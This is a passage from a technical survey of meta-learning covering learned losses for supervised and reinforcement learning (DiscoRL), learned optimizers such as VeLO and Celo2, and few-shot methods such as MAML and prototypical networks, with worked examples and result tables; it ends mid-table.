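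The learned losses seem to supply such a schedule. Their scale changes during training, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. They also tend to penalize serious mistakes heavily at first and more mildly later. They often flatten once the model has stopped improving, which in effect ends training. Some have the same dip and rise as label smoothing.

AdaLFL takes much more computation than training with the standard loss. Training ResNet-18 took 8.4 hours instead of 1.8, and the CIFAR-100 network took 50 hours instead of 9. Raymond and colleagues reply that the shorter times leave out the work of tuning a loss and a learning rate by hand, and that AdaLFL could update its loss less often. AdaLFL does automate the choice of loss, but it learns a new one for every dataset without using experience from earlier tasks, so the engineer would have to repeat the extra computation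 for each new table.

### Learning a whole rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has more room for a learned loss, because nobody tells the agent which action would have been right. The agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it receives rewards that may come long after the actions that led to them. Most algorithms therefore also train the agent to predict a useful quantity, usually the value of a situation, which is the total future reward expected from it.

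Agents often learn values by bootstrapping, which means correcting one prediction using a later one. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 and predicts a value of 5 for the situation it just reached. If it counts future rewards at 90%, the target for the previous situation is $1+0.9\times5=5.5$. The agent can learn from this target immediately instead of waiting for the game to end. Researchers developed value functions and bootstrapping by hand over many years.

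*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether an outer loop could find alternatives to basic concepts in reinforcement learning. Its Learned Policy Gradient is an update rule in which meta-training determines both what the agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions. The learned rule included a form of bootstrapping that the researchers had not built in. They meta-trained it only on toy environments, yet agents that used it learned to play Atari games, which are far more complex, to a "non-trivial" standard.

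Five years later, a team with several of the same members published a much stronger rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain on the project's web page, *disco rl*, that each agent has a policy and also outputs extra numbers in each situation, called predictions, which have no preset meaning. A neural network, the meta-network, uses these predictions and the agent's rewards to define the loss for both the policy and the predictions.

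At the start, the meta-network has random weights, so it is a random update rule and the predictions are meaningless. Discovery then repeats these steps:

1. A large population of agents acts, each in its own environment.
2. Every agent updates its policy and predictions using the same meta-network.
3. The program estimates how well the updated agents perform and calculates the meta-gradient of that performance.
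4. The outer loop uses the meta-gradient to improve the meta-network.

The meta-gradient relies on the same chain rule as in Bechtle and colleagues' method. If $\phi$ stands for the meta-network's weights, $\theta_i$ for agent $i$'s weights after its updates, and $J_i$ for its performance, then

$$\nabla_\phi J=\sum_i \nabla_\phi\theta_i\;\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i$$

Summing over agents largely cancels out changes that help in one game and hurt in most others, so the rule can keep only what is useful across many environments.

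The same process determines what the predictions mean. If agents would act better when one of their outputs rose shortly before a large reward, the meta-gradient favours a loss that trains the output to do this. Oh and colleagues examined the finished rule and found predictions that carried information about events a moderate time ahead. Some were about large rewards, and others were about the future entropy of the policy, which measures how undecided the agent is between its actions. An ordinary value function does not specifically predict either of these.

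The system ran hundreds of agents in parallel, and the computation was heavy enough to need special engineering. Besides mixed-mode differentiation and checkpointing, the team used lower-precision arithmetic and moved parameters out of the processors' memory ahead of time. They also made the whole process deterministic so that they could resume a run after a hardware failure and reproduce it exactly.

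### Does the learned rule work in new environments?

The team carried out two discovery runs. The first used the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark and produced the rule Disco57. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), agents trained with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on these games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. An interquartile mean averages the results after dropping the best and worst quarters. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. On that scale, the typical result would be nearly 14 times the human one.

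This remarkable score is only weak evidence of transfer, because the outer loop had tuned the rule on the same 57 games. As a better test, the team used the fixed rule to train new agents in environments that were not used to discover it. These were ProcGen, a set of games in which a program generates new levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. The team calls these tests zero-shot because the rule did not change, but the agents still had to learn each environment from scratch.

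The second run added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the Atari games and produced Disco103, named after the number of environments. The team then tested both rules on three other environments: Crafter, a survival game about gathering resources and making tools; NetHack, a complex dungeon game displayed as text; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL was better than or competitive with the best existing methods across the benchmarks as a whole. It also worked for agents with many more weights, and much more data, than those used for discovery.

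The rule's design helps explain this. Screen images and available actions differ completely between Atari and NetHack, but the loss depends on predictions and rewards, which every agent has. A rule that took raw images as input could have overfit far more easily to one set of games.

The rule also improved with the number, variety and complexity of the environments used for discovery, and with the total amount of experience. This fits the pump example, where more stations led to a better design. It also suggests why the 2020 rule did less well, since toy environments offered much less to learn from. But the two projects differ in other ways too, so the environments may not account for the whole improvement.

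The tests still cover only games and simulated worlds with a clear reward, where an agent can practise without limit. Success there does not show that the rule would suit a robot that wears out or a water company that can't afford thousands of failed pumps. The team has released Disco103 and its code under an open licence, so others can try the rule with less computation than repeating the discovery would take.

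### How much freedom should a learned loss have?

DiscoRL's meta-network could represent a huge range of update rules, including many that would never work. The alternative is to keep most of a proven algorithm and learn one part of it. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Chris Lu and colleagues learned the penalty that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Many successful algorithms include such a limit because an agent judges its actions from experience collected with the old policy.

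They relied on a theory called mirror learning, which describes which penalties are safe. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, so that $r=1$ means no change. The penalty must be zero at $r=1$, never negative, and flat at that point. For example, $(r-1)^2$ meets these conditions, but $|r-1|$ has a sharp corner at $r=1$ instead of being flat. When the penalty is flat there, a small enough step in a direction that improves the policy always gains more than the penalty takes away. Under idealised conditions, the theory guarantees that the policy never gets worse and eventually becomes the best possible one.

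Lu and colleagues first learned the penalty as a neural network that satisfies these conditions, then studied its shape and wrote a short formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, that captures its main features. The formula also worked well in environments outside meta-training. An engineer can read it and add it to existing software in a few lines, and it has a guarantee that DiscoRL lacks. But this approach could not have found new kinds of prediction, because the rest of the algorithm was fixed.

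The evidence on whether constrained or flexible losses transfer better is mixed. EvoMAL's short formulas transferred more reliably than loss networks, and when Goldie and colleagues compared ways of learning a similar penalty, the proposals closest to the standard formula did best in new environments. DiscoRL is far more flexible than any of these and still transferred well. One likely reason is that DiscoRL learned from 57 or 103 environments, while EvoMAL's transfer test used losses learned from a single dataset. With only a few source tasks, a constrained loss is the safer choice because it is less able to overfit them.

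Even in DiscoRL, people made many of the decisions. They chose the environments, and therefore the rewards, which define success for both the agents and the outer loop. They decided that an agent should have a policy and a set of predictions, that the loss should depend on those predictions and the rewards, and that the outer loop should improve the loss by meta-gradients. They also designed the agents' networks and the meta-network. Since a loss supplies only a gradient, each agent still needed an optimizer to turn it into weight changes.

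## Can the optimizer be learned, and does it work on larger models?

The simplest optimizer, plain gradient descent, multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, which works badly when some weights have much larger gradients than others. Adam, a very widely used optimizer for neural networks, corrects for this by keeping two running averages for each weight $\theta$. One, $m$, averages the gradient $g$, and the other, $v$, averages its square:

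$$m\leftarrow 0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow 0.999\,v+0.001\,g^{2},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the formula leaves out some small corrections. If a weight's gradient is always 10, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both settle at 10, and the weight moves by $\alpha$ at each step. It also moves by $\alpha$ if the gradient is always 0.001. But if the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, $\sqrt{v}$ is 1 while the size of $m$ is only about 0.05, so the weight hardly moves. A popular variant, AdamW, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay).

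People worked out this formula by hand. A learned optimizer replaces it with a small neural network whose own weights are the meta-parameters.

### Replacing the formula with a network

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used a small recurrent network that takes the loss gradient for one weight and outputs the change to that weight. The same network updates every weight but keeps a separate memory for each. The outer loop trained this network to lower the total loss over runs of 100 steps. On a tiny digit classifier, the learned optimizer beat Adam and other standard optimizers with tuned learning rates, even when the researchers doubled the classifier's width or added a layer. But it failed when they replaced the classifier's sigmoid units with ReLU units, a common alternative.

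Newer designs give the network more information. For each weight, Celo2 (2026) uses the weight's value and gradient, three running averages of the gradient (over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps), and an average of the squared gradient. It also uses averages of the squared gradient over the weight's row and column in its matrix. The network has two hidden layers of eight units and outputs the proposed change to that weight. Because it handles one weight at a time, it can train models of any size.

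Celo2's source tasks are four image classification problems that use a very small model and images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The outer loop uses persistent evolution strategies to lower the average loss over runs of 100 to 2,000 steps.

Four tasks offer little variety, so Moudgil and colleagues add more through task augmentation. For each run, the program draws a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. It divides the stored weights by this factor and multiplies them by it whenever the model uses them. With a factor of 100, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 0.005. The model's initial predictions stay the same, but adding 0.001 to the stored weight changes the weight in use by 0.1. The optimizer therefore has to work for weights on very different scales. Task augmentation was important for transfer. On a language model with 30 million weights, a simpler version of Celo2 reached a loss of 3.81 with it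 and 4.42 without it.

### Can more meta-training make an optimizer general?

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to meta-train a general optimizer using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation, the equivalent of running one of Google's AI chips for 4,000 months. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this was about ten times the computation needed to train GPT-3. The source tasks combined many datasets with many kinds of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and other learned optimizers.

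VeLO uses a recurrent network for each matrix of weights. This network takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and generates the weights of a tiny second network, which calculates the change to each individual weight. VeLO therefore controls the size of its own steps. It learned, without a programmed schedule, to start with small steps and to reduce them again towards the end of training.

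VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, which were similar to its source tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. On over 85% of the tasks, one VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs of another hand-designed optimizer, each with different settings.

The results were worse on tasks unlike the source tasks. Metz and colleagues report that VeLO fell behind standard optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights, and Moudgil and colleagues put the limit at 600 million. VeLO was unstable on a language model with 8 billion weights and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer. Its relative performance also declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, the maximum length used in meta-training. It did poorly when continuing to train an existing model, because its meta-training runs had always started from random weights.

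An independent test was less favourable still. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five standard optimizers on four larger tasks, leaving the standard ones at their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task, which involved graphs of molecules. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, although its validation loss was the lowest. (In Metz and colleagues' own tests on six such tasks, the molecule task was the only one where VeLO did worse than tuned Adam, so these comparisons depend heavily on the set-up.)

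Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO has no hyperparameters, because the user must give it the total number of training steps in advance. When they entered 75% of the number of steps that fit within the time limit, VeLO reached the target training loss on an advertising task but missed it on the molecule task. With the full number, the results were reversed.

### How does Celo2 work?

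Celo2 took only 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Update the running averages with the new gradients.
2. For each matrix of weights, rescale every input to a typical size of 1 across the matrix.
3. Apply the small network to each weight to get a matrix of proposed changes, $\Delta$.
4. Orthogonalise $\Delta$, which evens out the strength of the change in different directions.
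5. Divide the result by its root mean square, so that the typical change has size 1.
6. Multiply by a learning rate $\alpha$ that the user has chosen, and subtract the result from the weights.

With an optional weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the last two steps are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{rms}(\Delta)}-\alpha\lambda\theta$$

Suppose the network outputs changes of 0.003 and −0.004 for two weights. Their root mean square is about 0.0035, so step 5 turns them into 0.85 and −1.13. With a learning rate of 0.0002, the weights move by about 0.00017 and 0.00023 in opposite directions. Changes a hundred times as large would give the same result, so the network's output determines only the relative sizes and signs of the changes.

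Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times as large as the models in meta-training. Training was stable, and Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO. It also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training, and matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, Celo2 trained agents about as well as tuned AdamW did.

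### Why does Celo2 transfer better?

Normalising the output is part of the explanation. On the language model with 30 million weights, the simpler version of Celo2 had a loss of 3.96 with the network's raw output and 3.81 with normalised output. Adding normalisation only after meta-training didn't help (3.99), so the network has to be meta-trained with it. Larger networks, with 16 or 32 units per layer, did slightly worse than the one with eight.

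Orthogonalisation comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer. A matrix of proposed changes is often strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. If it has strength 3 in one direction and 0.03 in another, orthogonalising it brings both close to 1, so both directions contribute about equally to the update. This improved Celo2 even when the researchers added it after meta-training, and more when they included it from the start. Using AdamW for embeddings and simple parameters such as biases also helped, so Celo2 is partly hand-designed.

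A comparison with Muon suggests that Celo2's learned part contributes little. Muon orthogonalises a running average of the gradient, while Celo2 orthogonalises its network's output. Moudgil and colleagues tested both on a language model with 124 million weights, making the optimizers identical in every other respect. The final losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Celo2's default version, which lacks a scaling constant borrowed from Muon, did slightly worse at 3.3679.

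The other major change was to let the user set the learning rate again. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) had combined a learned update rule with a learned scheduler, a recurrent network that takes the loss and the training progress and outputs a learning rate. The researchers tested it on 17 small tasks with 2,000 steps each. The score was the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by the learned optimizer's final loss, so a score above 1 is better than Adam. The interquartile mean was 1.20 with the scheduler and 0.99 without it. Learning the schedule helped at this scale, provided that they trained the update rule first and then froze it. Training both together gave only 0.89, because the optimizer quickly overfitted the source tasks.

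However, Celo failed on large models, and Moudgil and colleagues blame its learned scheduler. The best learning rate they found for Celo2 fell 23-fold as models grew, from 0.000464 for 30 million weights to 0.0002 for 124 million and 0.00002 for 1.3 billion. AdamW's best rate fell even more steeply. A scheduler trained only on tiny models has no examples from which to learn this pattern, which may explain the failure. But Celo2 also differs from Celo in several other ways, and the researchers left a scheduler for Celo2 to future work, so no experiment isolates the effect of removing the scheduler.

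### Learning from the later stages of training

*Celo2* meta-trains its optimizer on short runs, which cover little of the later stages of training. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that every run in ordinary meta-training starts from random weights, so much of the computation goes into early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the state of each run at its lowest loss. The next run starts from that state with 80% probability, and otherwise from random weights. A chain of short runs can then reach tens of thousands of steps.

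On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because a half-trained optimizer makes errors that build up over a long run. ELO therefore begins by imitating a hand-designed optimizer, called the expert:

$$\mathcal{L}^{meta}=(1-a)\,\mathcal{L}^{imitation}+a\,\mathcal{L}^{task}$$

The number $a$ rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training. The imitation loss compares the direction and size of the learned update with the expert's, giving more weight to direction. The model's update is also a weighted average, with weight $a$ on the learned optimizer's update and $1-a$ on the expert's. By the end, only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer can become better than its expert.

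Huang and colleagues applied ELO to Celo2, with Muon as the expert, and to a simpler learned optimizer without orthogonalisation, with Adam as the expert. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, for a convolutional network and a vision transformer:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
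| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |

The simple optimizer improved greatly, while Celo2 had much less room to improve. The learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW to get these results, because they tended to overfit under the settings that suited AdamW.

On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than AdamW and Muon. At 1.3 billion weights it still beat AdamW and the original Celo2, but Muon did best. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They chose the 80% probability based on its results on the 124-million-weight language model, so the comparison at that size somewhat favours ELO.

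### Combining past gradients

An optimizer from October 2026 makes fewer predictions. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, store averages of past gradients over separate periods: the latest step, up to two steps before it, up to four before those, and so on. Six averages can cover 63 steps, and 18 can cover more than 250,000. For each group of up to 256 weights, a network with about 37,000 weights of its own predicts how much each average should count. The change to the group is

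$$\Delta\theta=-s\sum_{h}a_h S_h$$

where $S_h$ is a stored average, $a_h$ is its share of the total and $s$ is an overall scale. Suppose the stored averages for one weight are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, with shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.1, and with a scale of 0.5 the weight falls by 0.05. The network predicts the scale as well as the shares, so, unlike Celo2, this optimizer leaves no learning rate for the user to set.

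Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four tiny classification tasks. Choi and colleagues then tested the optimizer on new tasks without tuning it. The results are accuracies in percent, except for the two language models, where lower is better. The last column gives the best result from four hand-designed optimizers tuned for each task.

| Test | New optimizer | VeLO | Celo2 | Default Adam | Best tuned |
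|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny, loss | 3.462 | 3.846 | 5.162 | 3.781 | 3.636 (Adam) |
| GPT-Tiny, loss | 4.280 | 4.229 | 4.540 | 4.285 | 4.246 (AdEMAMix) |
| Vision transformer | 31.15 | 35.20 | 15.88 | 25.36 | 33.49 (AdamW) |
| Average of nine graph models | 76.44 | 75.38 | 74.49 | 73.78 | 76.22 (SGD with momentum) |

The new optimizer did well without tuning, but tuned AdamW and VeLO both beat it on the vision transformer. On the language models, Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer. When the new optimizer trained all of GPT-Tiny, the loss was 4.330, slightly worse than with default Adam. The hand-designed optimizers ran without a learning-rate schedule, which probably made them perform worse than they would in normal use.

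Celo2 leaves the learning rate to the user, so it needs tuning just as AdamW does. Its poor results show the disadvantage of this. For the vision transformer, Choi and colleagues set the rate to a constant 0.001, about 20 times the best rate that Moudgil and colleagues had found for a larger transformer on ImageNet.

The evidence on larger models is thin. On BERT-Base, which has 109.5 million weights, the new optimizer and default Adam both ended with a loss of 7.410. BERT-Tiny reached about 3.5 on the same kind of task, so it seems neither optimizer trained the larger model properly.

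### Does the saved tuning repay the meta-training?

| Optimizer | Meta-training | What the user sets | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | About 4,000 TPU-months | Number of steps | 8 billion weights (did poorly) |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | 1.3 billion |
| Celo2 with ELO | 6.4 GPU-hours | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | 1.3 billion |
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | 0.87 GPU-hours | No learning rate or schedule | 109.5 million |

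Meta-training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million hours on one chip. If tuning Adam for a task takes 15 one-hour runs and VeLO needs only one, VeLO saves 14 hours per task. It would have to replace Adam on more than 200,000 such tasks to save as much compute as its meta-training used. Metz and colleagues released VeLO publicly, so those tasks could be spread across many users, but Rezk and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the savings are this large.

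The case for Choi and colleagues' optimizer is much stronger. Their search for good AdamW settings for the vision transformer took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours, 8.6 times as long as the meta-training. The meta-training therefore took about as long as two of those runs, and it doesn't have to be repeated for the next task. But the search produced a model that was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with the learned optimizer.

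Meta-training Celo2 takes little compute, but using it saves little tuning. For the language models, Moudgil and colleagues considered seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, much as they would for AdamW, so any benefit has to come from better or faster training. Celo2 stores about five numbers for each weight of the model, including the weight itself, compared with Adam's three. Orthogonalisation makes the same number of training steps take about 1.3 times as long, so to save time Celo2 would have to match AdamW's result in fewer than 77% of the steps.

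The meta-training figures also leave out the computation used to design the optimizers. Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with each variant of Celo2 to choose the network's size and the form of its output, and Huang and colleagues chose ELO's settings in a similar way. From these experiments, the designers learned things about language models that they could not have learned from the four image tasks.

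Better optimizers would be most valuable for the largest models, where saving even a few percent of one training run would save many times the compute used for meta-training. However, Muon still did better than Celo2 with ELO at 1.3 billion weights, which is small for a current language model.

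## Does learning from many tasks let a model adapt from a few examples?

A learned optimizer still needs thousands of steps and plenty of data to train each new model, but an engineer often has very little. Suppose the water company wants software that recognises five new kinds of pump damage, and the engineer has one photograph of each. A network that starts from random weights would learn almost nothing useful from five images. But the company also has thousands of photographs of other kinds of damage. If a network could use those to learn how to tell kinds of damage apart, five new photographs might be enough.

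Learning a new task from a few examples is called few-shot learning, and it is a standard test of meta-learning. MiniImagenet, one of the most common benchmarks, has 100 classes with 600 small photographs of each. Researchers use 64 of the classes for meta-training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for meta-testing. For a 5-way 1-shot test task, a program picks five of the 20 test classes at random, with one photograph of each as the support set and other photographs of those classes as the query set. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Five similar animals are much harder to tell apart than five unrelated objects, so researchers report the average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

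### Comparing images with class averages

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, introduced a method that needs no training at all on the new task. A neural network $f_\omega$ turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The average embedding of a class's support images is the prototype of that class:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x\in S_k}f_\omega(x)$$

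Here $S_k$ is the set of support images for class $k$, and $|S_k|$ is how many there are. The model gives a new image $x$ a higher probability of belonging to a class if its embedding is closer to that class's prototype:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f_\omega(x)-c_k\rVert^{2}\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\lVert f_\omega(x)-c_j\rVert^{2}\right)}$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers. Two photographs of corrosion have embeddings (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the prototype for corrosion is (1, 0). Two photographs of cracks have embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 2), so the prototype for cracks is (2, 2). A new photograph with embedding (1, 1) is at a squared distance of 1 from the corrosion prototype and 2 from the crack prototype. The model therefore gives corrosion a probability of 73% and cracks 27%.

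Meta-training uses small tasks like those in meta-testing. A program repeatedly draws a task from the training classes, computes the prototypes from its support set, and adjusts the meta-parameters $\omega$ by gradient descent to raise the probability of the right class for the query images. The meta-parameters are the embedding network's weights, and the inner loop only averages the support images' embeddings to get each class's prototype. The weights stay fixed at meta-testing, as they do in tabular foundation models.

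With squared distances, the boundary between any two classes is flat in the space of embeddings. Such a simple rule is hard to overfit to a handful of examples, and the embedding network can still learn the complexity the images require. Snell and colleagues also found that networks meta-trained on 20-way tasks did better on 5-way tests than networks meta-trained on 5-way tasks. They suggest that harder tasks force the network to make finer distinctions.

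### Learning where to start

Prototypical networks are designed for classification. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Its meta-parameters are the model's starting weights $\theta$. For each task $i$, the inner loop takes one or a few gradient steps on the support set. With one step at learning rate $\alpha$, the adapted weights are

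$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop looks for the starting weights that give the lowest total loss after adaptation, measured on the query sets:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta'_i)=\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big)$$

Ordinary joint training would minimise $\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, the total loss before adaptation, and the two objectives can lead to very different starting weights. Suppose a model has a single weight and there are two tasks, with losses of $0.5\theta^2$ and $2(\theta-1)^2$. The first task's best weight is 0 and the second's is 1, but the second loss is four times as steep. (As before, the same loss serves for the support and query sets.)

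Joint training settles at $\theta=0.8$, close to the best weight for the steep task. MAML instead minimizes the total loss after each task has taken a gradient step. At a learning rate of 0.2, the slope of the first loss is $\theta$, so one step takes the weight to $0.8\theta$ and removes a fifth of the error. The slope of the second loss is $4(\theta-1)$, so one step removes four fifths of the error. The losses after adaptation are therefore $0.32\theta^2$ and $0.08(\theta-1)^2$, and their sum is smallest at $\theta=0.2$.

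| Starting weight | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| MAML, 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 |

MAML's starting weight has more than three times the loss of the other starting weight before adaptation, but less than a third of its loss afterward. One step nearly eliminates the error on the steep task, so MAML can start close to the best weight for the shallow task, where the error shrinks slowly. The advantage depends on adaptation being short. After ten steps, the total losses would be about 0.004 and 0.0002, so either starting weight would do for most purposes.

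Full MAML differentiates through the inner step, which requires second derivatives. First-order MAML needs less computation because it calculates the gradient at the adapted weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. In this example it settles at 0.5, where the total loss after adaptation is 0.10, worse than full MAML but still much better than joint training.

### The first results

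The 2017 papers compared the new methods with earlier ones on 5-way MiniImagenet tasks. All the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 28.86 | 49.79 |
| Matching networks | 43.56 | 55.31 |
| Learned update rule (LSTM) | 43.44 | 60.60 |
| First-order MAML | 48.07 | 63.15 |
| MAML | 48.70 | 63.11 |
| Prototypical networks | 49.42 | 68.20 |

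Matching networks, an earlier method, compare a new image with each support image instead of with class averages. The learned update rule is a recurrent network that adjusts the classifier's weights. When choosing among 20 of Omniglot's handwritten characters after seeing one example of each, MAML was right 95.8% of the time and prototypical networks 96.0%.

These results leave little doubt that a network can learn from many tasks to recognise new classes from a few images, though the reason is less clear. The very weak fine-tuning baseline makes meta-learning appear essential, but later experiments with ordinary training gave much better results than that baseline.

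### What changes during adaptation?

MAML could work in two ways. Its starting weights might let the whole network change quickly and usefully on each task. Or the network might already compute features, such as shapes and textures, that suit the new classes with little change. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* They trained a network with ordinary MAML, then froze the weights in some of its layers during adaptation to the test tasks.

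The last layer always has to change, because its outputs stand for different classes in each task. The first output might mean "dog" in one task and "aeroplane" in another. But freezing the four layers below it made little difference to accuracy on MiniImagenet:

| Frozen layers | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| First | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| First two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
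| First three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| All four | 46.3 | 61.0 |

Raghu and colleagues also measured how similar each layer's outputs were before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was above 0.9 for the four lower layers and below 0.5 for the last. The pattern was already present a third of the way through meta-training.

They then restricted the inner loop to the last layer during meta-training as well, a method they call ANIL (almost no inner loop). ANIL's accuracy was 46.7% on the 1-shot tasks and 61.5% on the 5-shot tasks, and each meta-training step took a little over half as long as in MAML. Finally, they removed the last layer of MAML's network at meta-testing and classified each image by its similarity to the support images. This version scored 48.0% and 62.2% without any gradient steps on the new task. It uses MAML's network in much the same way as a prototypical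 network.

So on this benchmark, nearly all of MAML's accuracy comes from reusing features. Adapting the lower layers adds about two percentage points with five images per class and almost nothing with one. However, the experiment tests only adaptation to a new task. The outer loop learned the features, and a different way of training might have produced worse ones.

### Can ordinary pretraining do the same?

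In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) learned the features without an outer loop. They merged all the training tasks into one classification problem. For MiniImagenet, a network learned to sort photographs into all 64 training classes at once. They then removed its last layer and froze the rest. For each test task, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the embeddings of the support images.

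They compared this with MetaOptNet, which used the same 12-layer network (ResNet-12) and was then one of the best meta-learning methods. TieredImageNet is a larger benchmark that puts related classes either all in training or all in testing.

| Method | MiniImagenet, 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-shot | TieredImageNet, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | 62.64 | 78.63 | 65.99 |
| Pretraining and logistic regression | 62.02 | 79.64 | 69.74 |
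| The same with self-distillation | 64.82 | 82.14 | 71.52 |

Self-distillation trains a second, identical network partly on the first one's predictions. Tian and colleagues got their best results with it, but it might also help a meta-learner, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. That row shows a tie on MiniImagenet and a clear lead on tieredImageNet.

Results from a smaller network show how weak the 2017 baseline was. A four-layer network, about the size that Snell and colleagues used, scored 55.25% on the 1-shot tasks and 71.56% on the 5-shot tasks with pretraining and logistic regression. Both scores are well above those of MAML and prototypical networks in the first results.

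Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite. In their experiments, features from ordinary classification training scored 39.7% on the 1-shot tasks, compared with 48.4% for features from MAML. Much of the disagreement is probably due to method, because Raghu and colleagues classified images by similarity, while Tian and colleagues fitted a classifier. In Tian and colleagues' tests on the larger network, replacing a nearest-neighbour rule with logistic regression and scaling every embedding to the same length raised 1-shot accuracy from 56.29% to 61.56%. That gain is bigger than most reported differences between meta-learning algorithms.

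The labels may not be essential either. Tian and colleagues also trained a larger network on the same photographs without their labels. Its 5-shot accuracy was 73.87%, compared with 73.81% for the same kind of network trained with labels. With one image per class, the network trained without labels was slightly less accurate.

### Does pretraining win on every kind of data?

The methods that Tian and colleagues compared often differed in more than one way. *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared pretraining with MAML on 21 benchmarks. It used the same network and optimizer for both and trained every model until it stopped improving.

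They reported the differences as effect sizes. An effect size (here, Cohen's $d$) is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results:

$$d=\frac{\text{average accuracy of pretraining}-\text{average accuracy of MAML}}{\text{pooled standard deviation across tasks}}$$

In one of Miranda and colleagues' comparisons on MiniImagenet, pretraining averaged 71.9% accuracy and first-order MAML 70.6%. Accuracy on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 8.6 percentage points. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the averages divided by this standard deviation, $1.3/8.6$, or 0.15. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Miranda and colleagues preferred this measure to a significance test because, with enough test tasks, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

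They also measured how diverse each benchmark's tasks were. For each task, they recorded which weights of a fixed network mattered most for solving it, then calculated the average distance between these records. Diversity was low for single collections of photographs, such as MiniImagenet, and high for Omniglot and most mixtures of datasets.

On average, pretraining did better on the low-diversity benchmarks (effect size 0.09) and MAML did better on the high-diversity ones (0.105). Both differences are below the threshold for a small effect. Miranda and colleagues conclude that pretraining is not always better and that diversity helps determine which method performs better.

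Their detailed results support the first conclusion much better than the second. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the nine low-diversity datasets on which they tested full MAML, here with ten adaptation steps:

| Dataset | Pretraining | MAML | Effect size |
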